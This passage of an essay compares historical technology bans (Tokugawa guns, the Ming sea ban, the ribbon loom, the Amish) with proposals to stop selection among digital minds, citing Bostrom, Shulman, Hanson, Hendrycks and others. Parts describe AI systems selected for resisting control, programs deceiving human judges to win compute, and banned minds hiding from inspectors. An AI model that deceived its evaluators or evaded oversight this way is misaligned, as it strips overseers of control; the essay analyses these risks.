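| 0.50 (secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with strong rivals has almost no advantage to protect, and the citizens will probably throw him out if he denies them the gains from new technology. A secure ruler will keep power whatever he does, so he may as well allow new technology and collect more tax. Only a ruler between these two has enough power to be worth protecting and enough reason to fear losing it. He is also more likely to block new technology if he gets income from the old order that it would not increase, such as rents from feudal estates.

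An external threat changes the calculation because a country with better technology is harder to invade. Suppose the ruler in the middle row has a 60% chance of avoiding invasion if he adopts the technology and a 50% chance if he blocks it. Adopting is then worth 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.50, and blocking is worth 0.90 × 0.5, or 0.45. He now adopts the technology, even though it still makes his own subjects more likely to remove him.

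Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European countries industrialised late. On an index that sets Britain's industrial output per person in 1900 at 100, Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 64 in 1860, while Russia rose only from 6 to 8. They argue that British landowners were secure enough to let industry grow, whereas the Russian monarchy feared what railways and factory towns would bring. Russia changed its policy after it lost the Crimean War, and industrialisation was followed by the revolution of 1905, as its rulers had feared. Acemoglu and Robinson call such interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say that they need statistical testing. $\mu$ is also hard to measure independently, so a historian who sees a ruler blocking a technology can always conclude that $\mu$ was in the middle range.

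The Tokugawa shoguns were secure only as long as nothing changed, so unlike the model's secure rulers, they had a reason to block new technology. In the model's terms, $\gamma\mu$ was large and $\mu$ was not, because better guns might have let a lord defy them. Their reaction to foreign threats also fits the model. Takashima, the advocate of Western gunnery, went from prisoner to chief instructor after Perry arrived. New weapons did help to remove the Tokugawa, but not only because of the shoguns' own choices, since the lords were buying rifles too. However, Acemoglu and Robinson already had Japan in mind as an example of external threat, so its good fit is not an independent test of their model.

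Ming China fits the model less well. In the 1550s, pirate raids led the court to tighten its restrictions on maritime trade, and it legalised that trade only after defeating the largest pirate bands. This fits the claim about secure rulers better than the claim about external threats, although the pirates were not the kind of threat the model describes, which is a technologically stronger foreign state.

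The ribbon loom fits the model least well. The loom threatened weavers' incomes, but the Holy Roman Emperor could have ignored the weavers without risking his position. Basel's council faced the same complaint from weavers and sided with merchants who offered a new export tax. Mokyr's account of pressure groups explains both decisions more simply. The model does not apply to the Amish, because they have no ruler who collects taxes or fears a coup.

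### Competition as the driving force

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more general account in 2015. He defended part of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. Most scholars used the term only as a criticism, since people do make choices about technology. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition limits which choices can last. A state that rejects a useful weapon may lose a war to one that accepts it, and a firm that rejects a cheaper process may lose its customers. The losers copy the winners or disappear. In the long run the survivors tend to use similar technology, and its spread looks inevitable even though nobody was forced to adopt it at any particular moment.

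This is a theory of selection, with $s$ set by how much a technology helps its users to win. It applies only where competition is strong enough that those who refuse the technology lose out. It also depends on the scale of analysis, because convergence is much easier to see when comparing continents over centuries than when following one town for ten years, where an observer will see argument and accident. A post on the Cosmos Institute's blog quotes a far less conditional claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses.

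Japan supports Dafoe's conditional version both before and after 1600. Morillo describes the regional domains of the sixteenth century as independent states in life-and-death competition, whose number fell steadily between 1477 and 1577. These domains developed massed infantry much as European states did. Morillo rejects technological determinism, but his evidence is consistent with selection by competition. New weapons stopped appearing under the Tokugawa peace and reappeared when military competition resumed. The ribbon loom illustrates the economic half of the theory, through competition between towns.

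The sea ban is harder to classify because no rival state defeated the Ming or forced them to trade. The pressure came from subjects who could make far more money by smuggling than by obeying. This economic competition within the empire wore down enforcement but did not eliminate the state.

On Dafoe's account, the Amish ban on cars should have failed first. Amish businesses compete with neighbours who drive, yet the ban has held for a century. It has lasted partly because the Amish face limited competition. The United States defends them from attack, and an Amish carpenter who earns less than his rivals can still rely on his church for support. The Amish have also relaxed their rules where commercial pressure is greatest, as many districts did by allowing mobile phones at work.

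Dafoe could also reply that the Amish are too small a group to matter at the scale his theory describes, since they did not stop cars from spreading across America. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. If any local exception can be dismissed as too small, only a freeze that covered most of the world for centuries could refute the theory, and none of the four freezes covered more than one country or empire.

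### Frey and the problem of changing course

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, a summary of his 2025 book *How Progress Ends*, the Oxford economist Frey (2025) argues that no single set of institutions is best for technology at all times. A centralised bureaucracy is good at adopting and scaling up techniques that already exist elsewhere. Once a country reaches the technological frontier, nobody knows which new idea will work, so it needs many people who can try different things without asking the same official for permission. Countries stagnate when they keep institutions that suited the earlier stage.

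His main examples come from the twentieth century. The Soviet Union caught up quickly through planned mass production but failed in computing, because officials in Moscow controlled the work at Zelenograd, its version of Silicon Valley. Close links between Japanese firms made the country's car workers 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but later protected established companies against software start-ups. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T helped keep the market open for newcomers. Domestic law can therefore have some of the effect that Mokyr attributed to rival states.

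According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, Frey argues that war has usually been what breaks up rigid institutions, although he hopes for a better way. The reviewer also objects that early Soviet growth figures are mostly party claims. If so, Frey's case for central control during economic catch-up is weaker, at least where it relies on the Soviet Union.

The German loom bans fit Frey's explanation fairly well. A merchant smuggled the machine into Basel on his own initiative, and decades later the Prussian and Saxon governments used permits and subsidies to spread a design that others had already shown to work. Japan's rearmament, a clear case of catching up, fits badly because rival domains made better use of foreign rifles than the shogunate did, although a central government later took over the harder job of learning to make modern rifles. Frey also says little about why a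 ban lasts. Amish districts are about as decentralised as institutions can be, and they use their freedom to experiment partly to find ways of doing without things.

### Technologies that people left alone

If competition made adoption inevitable, it should be hard to find valuable technologies that people deliberately left unused. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to AI and other powerful technologies, looked for them in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The paper examines cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Its examples include nuclear power and geoengineering.

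In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, 70–80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions. Italy had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. That accident also led Germany to close its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that shutting half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because safety rules kept changing, and companies almost stopped building them.

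The votes and closures are well documented, but the estimates of what countries gave up vary in quality. The €50 billion total for Italy came from a government that wanted to build reactors. AI Impacts calculates that the United States would directly save $16 billion a year if nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of US electricity. If it replaced natural gas, the saving would be marginal, and gas has already displaced much of the coal. Much of the remaining benefit would be cleaner air and a more stable climate, which power companies cannot sell.

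Italy's vote against nuclear power was also a local restraint. It did not stop the technology elsewhere, and France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors, so Italy could return to it. Coda Story reports that the Italian cabinet has approved a draft law to allow this, partly because of high energy bills and dependence on Russian gas. Acemoglu and Robinson's claim about external threats suggests a similar outcome.

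The restraint on geoengineering comes closer to a worldwide freeze. AI Impacts studied a proposal to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The direct costs would be perhaps $1–10 billion a year, and the benefits could reach $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Because of a taboo, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked. AI Impacts counted two attempted experiments with stratospheric particles since 2010, and neither took place.

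*An Ethical Evaluation of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* reports that opposition from environmental groups and indigenous peoples had prevented field tests, and that Harvard's planned experiment was postponed indefinitely in April 2021. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes a city council that shut down an experiment with a different method, sea-salt mist.

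It is less certain that anyone was strongly tempted. The trillions are a worldwide total for the middle of the century, and AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year. In its summary of the project, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is hard to tell who could capture the value. In the earlier formula, $s$ depends on what the adopter gains, so a benefit spread over the whole world adds little to it.

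These examples rule out the simplest form of technological inevitability, since voters and scientists held back technologies that would probably have paid for themselves. They count less against Dafoe's account, because a country without reactors can still buy electricity or gas, and no army has gained an advantage from cooling the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing a new invention is much easier than preventing the spread of an existing one. Japan's experience again fits this claim, since flintlocks remained curiosities there while old matchlocks stayed in the villages. The German bans also partly fit, because the ribbon loom was already in use in several countries by 1685.

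### How much four cases can support

With only four cases, it is easy to find a factor that seems to explain which freezes lasted. Suppose Japan and the Amish are counted as lasting freezes and the other two as failures. A yes-or-no factor that is unrelated to duration, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, has a one-in-eight chance of being present in both lasting freezes and absent from both failures, or the reverse. Someone who checks ten independent factors of this kind has about a 74% chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly. There are many more than ten to choose from, including the size of the territory, the distance to the nearest rival and the religion of the people involved.

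The division between bans that lasted and bans that failed is also uncertain, because the Ming ban would look more like a success if it was effective for 150 years. The four cases are not fully independent either. Japanese silver paid for much of the smuggling that undermined the Ming ban, and the same trading networks may have brought Japan its first guns. Both Asian freezes were partly responses to the same regional system of trade and piracy.

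Comparisons within a case are often more informative, such as the earlier one between Basel's ribbon weavers and its silk dyers, who dealt with the same council. Morillo could also check whether guns or strong rulers came first in Japan, which makes his use of the case stronger evidence than the fact that the country had both.

A single well-documented case can refute a universal claim. Japan went 217 years with hardly any new kinds of gun, which disproves the idea that no country can hold back a better weapon. The Ming government's failure to enforce its ban on private sea trade disproves the opposite idea, that a powerful central government can stop whatever it forbids.

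In the four cases, freezes seem to have lasted longest where breaking them brought little net gain. A Tokugawa lord had no war in which to use a better gun, and an Amish man who buys a car risks losing his place in the community. Smugglers and ribbon merchants, by contrast, could grow rich by breaking the bans. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the formula, but it is drawn from the same four cases it is supposed to explain.

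More examples of restraint would not be enough to test an explanation of why some bans lasted. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven further, uninvestigated possibilities, from airships to chemical weapons, but it includes only cases of restraint. A fair test would begin with attempted bans, chosen without regard to how they ended. For example, one could take every petition against a machine in a single town's records and find out what happened to each.

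## The case for stopping selection among digital minds, from 1863 to the present

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by a young Englishman named Samuel Butler. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery and concluded that machines were evolving too and might come to enslave people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society destroys its recent machines to stop their evolution. In the earlier formula this is a purge, which works only until someone rebuilds the machines.

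*Erewhon* also raises the possibility that machines could become conscious, but it mainly warns about what they would do to people. Later writers also ask what competition would do to the minds taking part.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has tended to produce more valuable forms of life and will probably continue to. He describes two futures in which complexity keeps increasing while everything people care about disappears.

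In the first scenario, which Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload their minds and make many copies. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic or manage its own life, because it can rent a better module for each task. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and their rivals gradually outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, as long as the machines are conscious and their lives can go well or badly.

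He admits that the scenario might not work, because the modules might have to fit together so closely that a complete, roughly human mind remains the most efficient unit. But human minds may be efficient only under the limits of human neurons, and he sees no good reason to be confident that they would remain efficient without those limits.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds are still conscious, but their lives are barely worth living. People enjoy jokes, games, love and music partly because these helped their ancestors reproduce. In a digital economy, the minds that multiply fastest might do nothing but repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

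Bostrom thinks it possible but doubtful that play and art would survive among uploads as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and much human display may work the same way. But much animal display serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. They could also hire auditors to inspect their abilities directly, as a bank checks an applicant's accounts. And some displays that take effort or risk, such as gang violence, have little value in themselves.

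### Why he thinks people's present comfort is temporary

Both scenarios depend on the fitness landscape, the relation between a mind's traits and how fast it multiplies. Bostrom argues that people today are far from where selection would take them. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, but hardly anyone does. People inherited desires that once led to large families, but contraception lets them satisfy those desires without having large families.

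Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) put recent growth at about 3% a year for the economy and just over 1% for the population, and this gap is one reason people are well off. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once and would need no childhood. If they did so freely, their numbers would outgrow any economy, and average income would fall to what it costs to keep a mind running. Settling space would not help for long, because even an expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, while unrestricted copying increases the population exponentially.

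### From the fitness landscape to a singleton

Bostrom sees two possible remedies if competition leads to one of these futures. Minds that value consciousness and leisure (he calls them "eudaemonic") could prevent rivals that lack those values from arising, or they could change conditions so that such rivals no longer multiply faster.

Bostrom rejects the first as a complete solution. Software can check that a copy is identical to the original, so accidental mutations need not be a problem. But minds also change by learning, adding abilities and exchanging modules, and nobody could predict all the results. Preventing every dangerous change might require a society that allows no experiments at all. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it, so they would be in the population from the start. Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is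 both practical and ethical.

He prefers the second remedy, in which a government would tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it is most useful but no longer crowd those minds out. The government would not need to eliminate other kinds of mind. A robot without feelings that makes everyone richer is welcome, provided that it doesn't take over the resources eudaemonic minds live on.

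Bostrom gives several reasons why those who value such minds couldn't simply pay for them. Minds that gain enough power may rob their neighbours, or get governments to write unfair laws for them. The eudaemonic minds' values may drift. There is also a free-rider problem, since a million people might all want a good distant future while each sees that his own contribution would make almost no difference.

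A single country can't solve the problem either, because it still competes with other countries. Suppose two powers start at the same size, and either would double every month if it put all its output into growth. If one of them spends a tenth of its output on leisure, its share of the total falls from half to about 30% in a year and to 1% in five and a half years. It might give up the policy well before then, once its leaders saw this coming. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy, since it has no outside competitor.

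Bostrom states with confidence that human desires are out of step with present conditions, that uploads could multiply faster than any economy could grow, and that a local power that protects less productive minds will lose ground to powers that don't. He presents both scenarios only as possibilities. The most important premise is that the fitness landscape makes one of them the default, and he says that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption". So the argument establishes at most that *if* free competition would destroy what people value, only a singleton could prevent it. He adds that even if this is so, which policies to support now is a separate question.

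The conclusion also depends on the local power's disadvantage persisting. If a country could protect leisure without becoming less competitive, perhaps because rested minds worked better, it could do so alone. Bostrom allows for this case but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Does competition have to produce evolution?

In January 2004 the computer scientist Metzger told an internet mailing list that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravitation. He thought selection would continue wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disagreed on the list and set out his reasons at greater length in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He started from an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form is

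$$\text{change in the average trait} = \operatorname{Cov}(\text{relative fitness},\ \text{trait})$$

Suppose one mind in ten enjoys leisure and such minds leave 10% fewer copies than the rest. The covariance between enjoying leisure and number of copies is about −0.009, so in one generation their share falls from 10% to about 9.1%. If all minds left the same number of copies, or all had the same attitude to leisure, the covariance would be zero and the share that enjoys leisure would stay the same.

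Yudkowsky takes the equation to show that competition alone cannot build anything complicated. Selection also needs differences that last through many generations of accurate copying. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. A gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread, and another useful gene can build on it only after that. Companies compete and sometimes fail, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, and companies have existed for perhaps ten generations. People design the complicated features of companies, and bankruptcy adds only a little selection afterwards.

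He then considered machines that copy themselves perfectly. Engineers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole, and no altered machine would work. A few heritable assembly errors might still occur, but they would hardly matter. In his example, an ordinary device copies itself in 1,000 seconds and one with a helpful error in 999.99999. By the earlier formula, the faster variant would need about two billion doublings to go from one in a million to half the population, but fewer than 300 doublings would use up every atom in the visible universe.

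If digital minds checked their goals in the same way, those goals might hardly vary. However, Bostrom's argument does not require new complex adaptations. A reader made this point under Yudkowsky's post, using the example of nanobots with a built-in circuit that shuts off their copying. If one nanobot loses the circuit, its descendants can spread without limit after a single step of selection. Perfect copying also preserves any initial differences. An upload that wants to fill the world with copies of itself will pass that desire on intact, so accurate inheritance would help it take over.

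Yudkowsky also argued that selection needs frequent deaths to free up resources. This is a good objection to the example of the two powers, since the faster one would have to double 66 times before its rival fell to 1%, and both would run out of materials long before that. Metzger had replied on the list that single-celled organisms evolve without a fixed lifespan, and that deaths would continue when "less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". Selection among digital minds might not require conflict, since their owners can replace them.

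Yudkowsky's objection therefore works well against the idea that blind mutation will steadily redesign digital minds, but less well against the idea that traits some minds already have will spread.

### Groups of copies that act as one

In 2010 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that competition among uploads, also called emulations, would probably favour groups over individuals. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the idea to intelligent programs in general.

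Such a group would be more productive because its members don't mind being deleted. A rested, focused worker gets far more done than a tired or bored one. A superorganism could save a copy of its best worker at her best moment, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. The superorganism could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest. In a market where wages have fallen to the price of computer time, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid uploads that want to go on living.

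Willingness to die would also be an advantage in war. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its enemy by striking first, though the retaliation would kill 90% of its own people. This would be a disaster for a country of individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

Shulman adds to Bostrom's account that selection could act on lineages of copies and make individuals' attachment to their own lives a handicap. Shulman also describes a possible way to build a singleton. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted mind, perhaps one for every resident, and restore each from the same saved state before its loyalties could drift. Two governments that distrusted each other could send joint teams of such copies to inspect both territories. Shulman points out that this method could help prevent the competition Bostrom fears, but could also support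 "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Robin Hanson was not convinced by Shulman's argument. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he observes that organisms and human organisations share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one, so a firm has more common purpose than a nation. He takes this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain, especially when different parts of a system have to adapt to different conditions. A superorganism that keeps returning to one saved mind loses what its other copies have learned, and there may be no easy way to merge a thousand specialists into one mind. Its workers would all be fairly good at everything, but they would compete against copies that are each excellent at one job. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an upload could agree before it is created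 to stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

Hanson's examples come from creatures that can't be restored from a backup, so they don't directly refute Shulman. Hanson's point about lost learning is stronger, because the resets that keep copies loyal also erase what they have learned. How large a superorganism could grow probably depends on how much its members need to learn on the job. If they need to learn a lot, Shulman's police force would also have trouble, since officers who forget each day's work would struggle to investigate anything complicated.

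### From uploads to today's AI

In 2023 Hendrycks made the argument less dependent on distant technology. He thinks commercial and military rivalry is already selecting among AI systems, so the argument doesn't require uploads to exist. Developers under pressure will keep and copy whatever works, even if it works partly by resisting control, and no one has to intend that result. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how this challenged a common assumption that an AI, not having been shaped by evolution, would have no survival instinct unless somebody gave it one.

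In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues moved the focus from the AIs to the institutions around them. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions that rely on people may lose out to institutions that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want. People could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Even perfectly obedient AIs might not prevent this, because the selection would be among firms and governments.

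The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks such arguments move too quickly from selection to danger. "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction", he writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). People have bred wolves into dogs and wild grasses into wheat. In 2025 he and Simon Friederich proposed that AI could also remain under human control if people directed its evolution from the top down, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. On this view, people should keep control of breeding but don't have to stop selection altogether.

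*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) offers a way to examine that hope. In its model, each AI designs its successors, and humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get. An AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself, whereas a random mutation changes a genome only slightly. Harris therefore represents evolution as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design.

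A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose one program leaves three successors, and every later program in its line leaves one. Another program leaves a single successor, and every later program in its line leaves two. The tenth generation has 3 members in the first line and 512 in the second.

Harris proves that fitness need not rise in this model, since a line of programs may design worse and worse successors. But he also finds a condition under which selection becomes reliable. Suppose every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which from then on produces only exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest fitness of any reachable program. The locked copies preserve each gain while other descendants introduce changes. This result counts against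 the hope that error-checking will stop selection, because exact copying is what makes selection work here.

The model also creates a difficulty for Boudry. It describes breeding, because humans control reproduction throughout. But if a program gets computing power both for being useful and for convincing its human judges that it is more useful than it is, and the two contributions add together, selection favours programs that are both capable and deceptive. Harris suggests rewarding performance on a well-defined computational task instead of relying on human judgement. That would help where such a task exists, but it is hard to imagine one for honesty or good advice. The model leaves out AIs that can communicate with one another or change their designs in response to what people do, and either ability could make control harder.

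In another recent model, selection may reward some caution. AIs of one lineage share weights (the numbers set by training) and often infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) applies earlier work by Brennan and Lo to this kind of risk. When bad luck affects a whole lineage at once, selection favours the highest average *logarithm* of growth, which penalises disasters heavily.

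For example, suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A risky action leaves three copies in a good year and none in a bad one, while a safe action always leaves one. The risky action leaves 1.5 copies on average, but a lineage that always takes it dies out in the first bad year. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a quarter of its members take the risk each year, and it grows by about 6% a year. So the winners need not be the most reckless, but they need not be conscious or kind either, and this kind of caution would be compatible with Bostrom's scenarios.

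### Could the cure be worse?

Hanson also objects to the remedy, because he thinks a central power strong enough to stop evolution could do more harm than the competition it was meant to prevent. *Dangers of Competent Governance* gives one reason. Weak governments, he suggests, may have been a large part of why past cultures faced so much competition, which led them to adapt. A more competent government could keep a place running with much less competition, so its culture could drift further into dysfunction. He expects more competent government to be good in the very long run, because places whose governments had better goals would improve faster, but the transition might be painful. A singleton would lack this long-run correction, because no other place would be left to do better.

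Bostrom and Shulman both accept that a singleton could turn into a permanent tyranny. Bostrom replies that it could take many forms, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. A singleton could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, because it could still step in if one turned out badly.

That only partly answers Hanson. To step in later, a singleton would have to notice any dangerous development anywhere and be strong enough to suppress it, so even one with very few laws would need great power. Whether it could last is a separate question. If a permanent tyranny and Bostrom's empty future are about equally bad, a singleton is worth the risk only if it is less likely to go wrong than free competition. Bostrom gives no probability for either.

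### What exactly would have to stop?

A ban on copying, the obvious option, would stop selection completely only if it also covered owners who replace one mind with another, and it would give up much of what makes digital minds useful. A milder rule could let every kind of mind make copies at the same rate. That would stop selection among existing kinds, but someone would have to decide what counts as a kind and track the number of copies of each.

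A ban on modification would keep new variants from appearing, but it wouldn't stop existing ones from spreading at different rates. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. To stop Lamarckian evolution, a ban would have to cover more than source code. It would also have to require erasing what minds learn or prevent them from passing it on. Together, strict bans on copying and modification would produce the static society that Bostrom considers undesirable.

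The remaining possibility is to control access to resources. A mind needs hardware to run and multiply, so an authority could let minds copy and change but keep the unwanted kinds from gaining by it. If minds multiply in proportion to their income after tax, and those that take no leisure earn 20% more than the rest, a tax of one-sixth on their income cancels the advantage. If they earn ten times as much, the tax has to be 90%, and the reward for evading it is much larger. The authority must also know which minds to tax, and Harris's result suggests that some of them would be good at hiding what kind they are.

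In Price's equation, the covariance between what people value in a mind and how fast that mind multiplies must not be negative. This means that minds must not gain hardware *because* they have given up consciousness, leisure or honesty, and the same must hold for firms and countries. The argument does not require that everyone have equal resources.

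## What carries over from the historical cases to digital minds

Nobody has yet tried to stop selection among digital minds, so the Ming court and the Amish are only analogies. They are useful if the pressures that ended or strained the old freezes would also affect a new one. Four pressures recur in the historical cases: rivals beyond the ban's reach, leaks driven by demand, enforcers who changed their minds, and people who adapted within the rules. Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a single power governing all digital minds, could succeed, so the question is how many of these pressures it would face.

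### Rivals beyond the reach of the ban

A government of the whole Earth would face no outside pressure of the kind that came from Basel and Commodore Perry. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list foreign intervention among the reasons past governments did not last. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) One of their examples is Japan, which they think almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. This repeats Perrin's mistake about how many guns Japan had, but the example still supports their point because Japan's freeze on new kinds of gun did end when foreigners came.

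People can also turn against a policy when they see rivals doing better without it. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Prussian officials made a similar comparison when they saw how cheap Swiss ribbons were. The subjects of a world government would have no rivals to compare themselves with, so they might never learn how much a bad policy was harming them.

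A singleton by definition has no outside rivals, so the difficulty is in creating the singleton. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a world government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. That is reasonable, but any authority that covers only part of the world still faces outside rivals, as the shogunate did.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes two ways around this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries could sign a treaty and build their police and military AIs to enforce it, provided each could inspect the other's AIs well enough to verify their goals, which nobody can do yet. Alternatively, defending territory might become so much easier than attacking it that no power could conquer another. A country that protected leisure or consciousness could then survive beside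 more productive neighbours, much as the Amish do, but without depending on those neighbours' goodwill. Its share of all resources would still shrink if its neighbours kept expanding.

A singleton could also create its own rivals by sending settlers into space. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. They would have to check their copies more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant government might have to stop anyone leaving without permission until it controlled the accessible regions of space. After that, the only outsiders would be alien civilisations, which they don't expect anyone to meet for billions of years.

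### How fast a leak would grow

World government would not prevent leaks, because smugglers would live inside its borders. The earlier formula gives a sense of the speed. Suppose one digital mind in a million belongs to a banned kind whose numbers grow 1% a day faster than everyone else's. It makes up half the population after

$$t = \frac{\ln(999{,}999)}{0.01} \approx 1{,}380 \text{ days}$$

or about 3.8 years. With an advantage of 10% a day, it takes about 138 days. If the banned kind doubled every day while the rest held steady, which is within the range Bostrom thinks possible, it would take about 20 days.

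These figures assume that nobody detects and deletes any copies and that the banned minds never run short of hardware. To relax the first assumption, suppose inspectors delete a fraction $r$ of the banned copies each day. The rest survive, so the growth-rate advantage falls from $s$ to

$$s' = s + \ln(1-r)$$

where the logarithm is negative. The table shows how long the banned kind then takes to reach half the population.

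| Banned copies deleted each day | Advantage of 1% a day | Advantage of 10% a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 years | 138 days |
| 0.5% | 7.6 years | 145 days |
| 0.9% | 39 years | 152 days |
| 5% | Never | 284 days |
| 9% | Never | 6.6 years |
| 10% | Never | Never |

Enforcement works if inspectors delete copies of the banned kind slightly faster than it gains on the rest. The threshold is about 1% of copies a day for the slower variant and 9.5% for the faster one. For a kind that doubles every day, inspectors would have to find and delete half of its copies daily. Just below the threshold, small changes in effort greatly change how long a takeover takes. Cutting deletions from 0.9% to 0.5% a day shortens the slower variant's takeover from 39 years to less than eight.

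The table also assumes that every banned copy is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose the advantage is 10% a day and inspectors delete 20% of ordinary banned copies daily, well above the threshold, but one banned copy in a thousand is hidden so well that they delete only 1% of such copies a day. The banned share of the population falls by about 96% in five weeks, so the inspectors seem to be winning. By then, however, most of the remaining banned copies are the well-hidden kind. Their share of the population is back to one in a million by day 77 and reaches half after about 230 days.

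Müller and his co-authors compare this effect to antibiotic resistance. An enforcement agency that reported only its total deletions would have thought it was succeeding during the first month. It would need to know what kinds of mind it was missing, which is much harder to measure. The Ming court had the same problem when its patrols left smuggling to people who could fight.

Limits on hardware could help the authority considerably. If banned minds can run only on the 1% of computers that escape inspection, they can't exceed about 1% of the population unless they capture more computers or someone builds more. Advanced chips are also much harder to make in secret than a two-masted junk. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment that prints them.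 Inspectors could watch a few factories fairly easily, but they would have more trouble with chips that people already own, or with software that becomes efficient enough to run on ordinary chips.

### Can AI keep an enforcer from changing its mind?

The Ming ban ended because a new emperor allowed what his predecessor had refused. Saxony banned the ribbon loom and later paid for it, and the shogun Yoshimune relaxed Tsunayoshi's rules on shooting. These policies changed without anyone overthrowing the government, because those in power died, found new sources of revenue or decided that the old policy had been a mistake.

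A lasting freeze may be easier to achieve with AI than the historical cases suggest, and *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument for that view. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI could remove a government's problem of succession, prevent its enforcers' values from drifting and make rebellion practically impossible. They claim that such a government would be feasible, and treat whether anyone would build it as a separate question.

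Digital minds could preserve a founder's intentions better than written orders can. The Hongwu emperor left written orders, and his successors could only guess whether he would have accepted a licensed port at Yuegang. A future government could store a copy of its founder's mind, or an AI trained to understand the founder's aims, and consult it about each new case. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Digital error correction could keep the stored mind accurate for millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

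It is uncertain how much the deaths of leaders have mattered. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. But Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

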